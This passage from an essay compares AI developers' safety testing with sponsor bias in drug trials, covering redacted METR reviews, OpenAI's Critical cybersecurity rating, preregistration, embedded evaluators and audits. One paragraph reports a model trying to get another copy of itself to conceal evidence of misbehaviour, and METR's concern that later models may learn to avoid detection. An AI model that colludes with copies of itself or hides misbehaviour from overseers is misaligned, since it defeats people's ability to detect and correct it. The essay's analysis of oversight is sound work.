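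Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR.

Some details of AI research could be dangerous if published, so Anthropic has a better excuse for withholding them than a drug company usually has for withholding a trial. But the same details are commercially valuable, so withholding them also benefits Anthropic. METR's right to announce that evidence is missing helps a little, whereas doctors reading about antidepressants had no warning that a third of the trials were missing from journals.

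### Findings against the developer's interest

Developers do publish unwelcome results. In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for a model at the lower High level, and also during development for a Critical one. The rating therefore brought OpenAI extra work and restrictions, which a company determined to produce only reassuring results would have avoided by finding a reason to rate the model High.

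OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared these problems. It said it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible problems, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Anthropic invited METR in, and the resulting criticism appeared in the month Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public.

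These cases are good evidence that developers don't hide everything damaging, but weaker evidence that the overall picture is unbiased. Drug companies also published some of their failed antidepressant trials, and the drugs still looked more effective in the journals than they were. A high danger rating can also help a developer commercially, because customers can take it as a sign that the model is extremely capable. Admitting that its safeguards don't work would be more clearly against the developer's interest.

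### No equivalent of the Cochrane review

To measure a sponsor effect in AI, researchers would have to compare many safety results from developers with independent results for the same models. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison on any scale, so AI has no equivalent of the Cochrane evidence. METR's reviews of Anthropic come closest. METR found gaps in the company's reasoning and disagreed with part of its verdict, but the reviews cover one company and one kind of risk, so they can't show how often developers' results lean towards finding their models safe.

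A useful study need not be large. Researchers could run the same safety test, with the same harness and scoring rule, on 20 models whose developers had already published a result. If developers had no bias, each new result would be equally likely to fall above or below the published one. At least 15 of the 20 would differ in the same direction by chance only about 4% of the time.

The study would have to include models from several companies, and the researchers would need versions without the safeguards that block dangerous requests. At present, only the developers can provide those versions. The researchers would also have to choose the models in advance, or they could introduce a selection bias of their own.

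### Remedies for each choice

Most of these choices have a matching remedy, but each remedy has limits:

| Choice | What would limit it | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | A plan fixed before the first run | Behaviour that the plan did not foresee |
| Harness | The same plan, or results from every harness used | Set-ups that nobody tried |
| Grader | Outsiders regrade a random sample | Work missing from the records |
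| Best of many versions | A fresh test of the chosen version | Other tests that the developer keeps private |
| Omitted results | Evaluators inside the company, or audits | Evidence that the developer may redact |

A developer could register its safety tests as sponsors register trials, naming the model version, harness, scoring rule and grader before running them. Because published tasks could end up in a model's training data, the developer could leave the full plan with an outside body and publish only a summary. AI safety tests appear to have no public register comparable to ClinicalTrials.gov.

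Reporting standards are easier to introduce. STREAM, proposed in 2025, sets out what a developer should disclose about its tests for chemical and biological dangers, so that readers can judge how much the results mean. Like the checklists for clinical trials, it depends on developers choosing to follow it and on someone checking that they have. Outsiders can also score disclosure item by item, as in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. Anthropic received one point for describing how it acquires training data. Such scores reward a company for supplying information, but they don't show whether it left out an unfavourable test.

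Embedded evaluators have a better chance of finding omissions because they can see unreleased models and talk to the staff who ran the tests. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit them, and by early November both had made agreements with evaluators, though OpenAI's came with limits. Singh and colleagues proposed that no company should be able to withdraw a score from Chatbot Arena after submitting a model, and the same rule could apply to safety tests. An evaluator could keep a list of every safety test the company starts and publish the number that never appeared in a system card.

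The companies still choose their evaluators. Anthropic likens its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But those examiners answer to a regulator, and the banks can't turn them away. Audits under a law such as Illinois's SB 315 could come closer to that model. Their value would depend on whether auditors could inspect the raw records, including runs the developer had left out. An auditor who checked only whether a company had followed its own rules would have to pass a company that had followed lenient ones.
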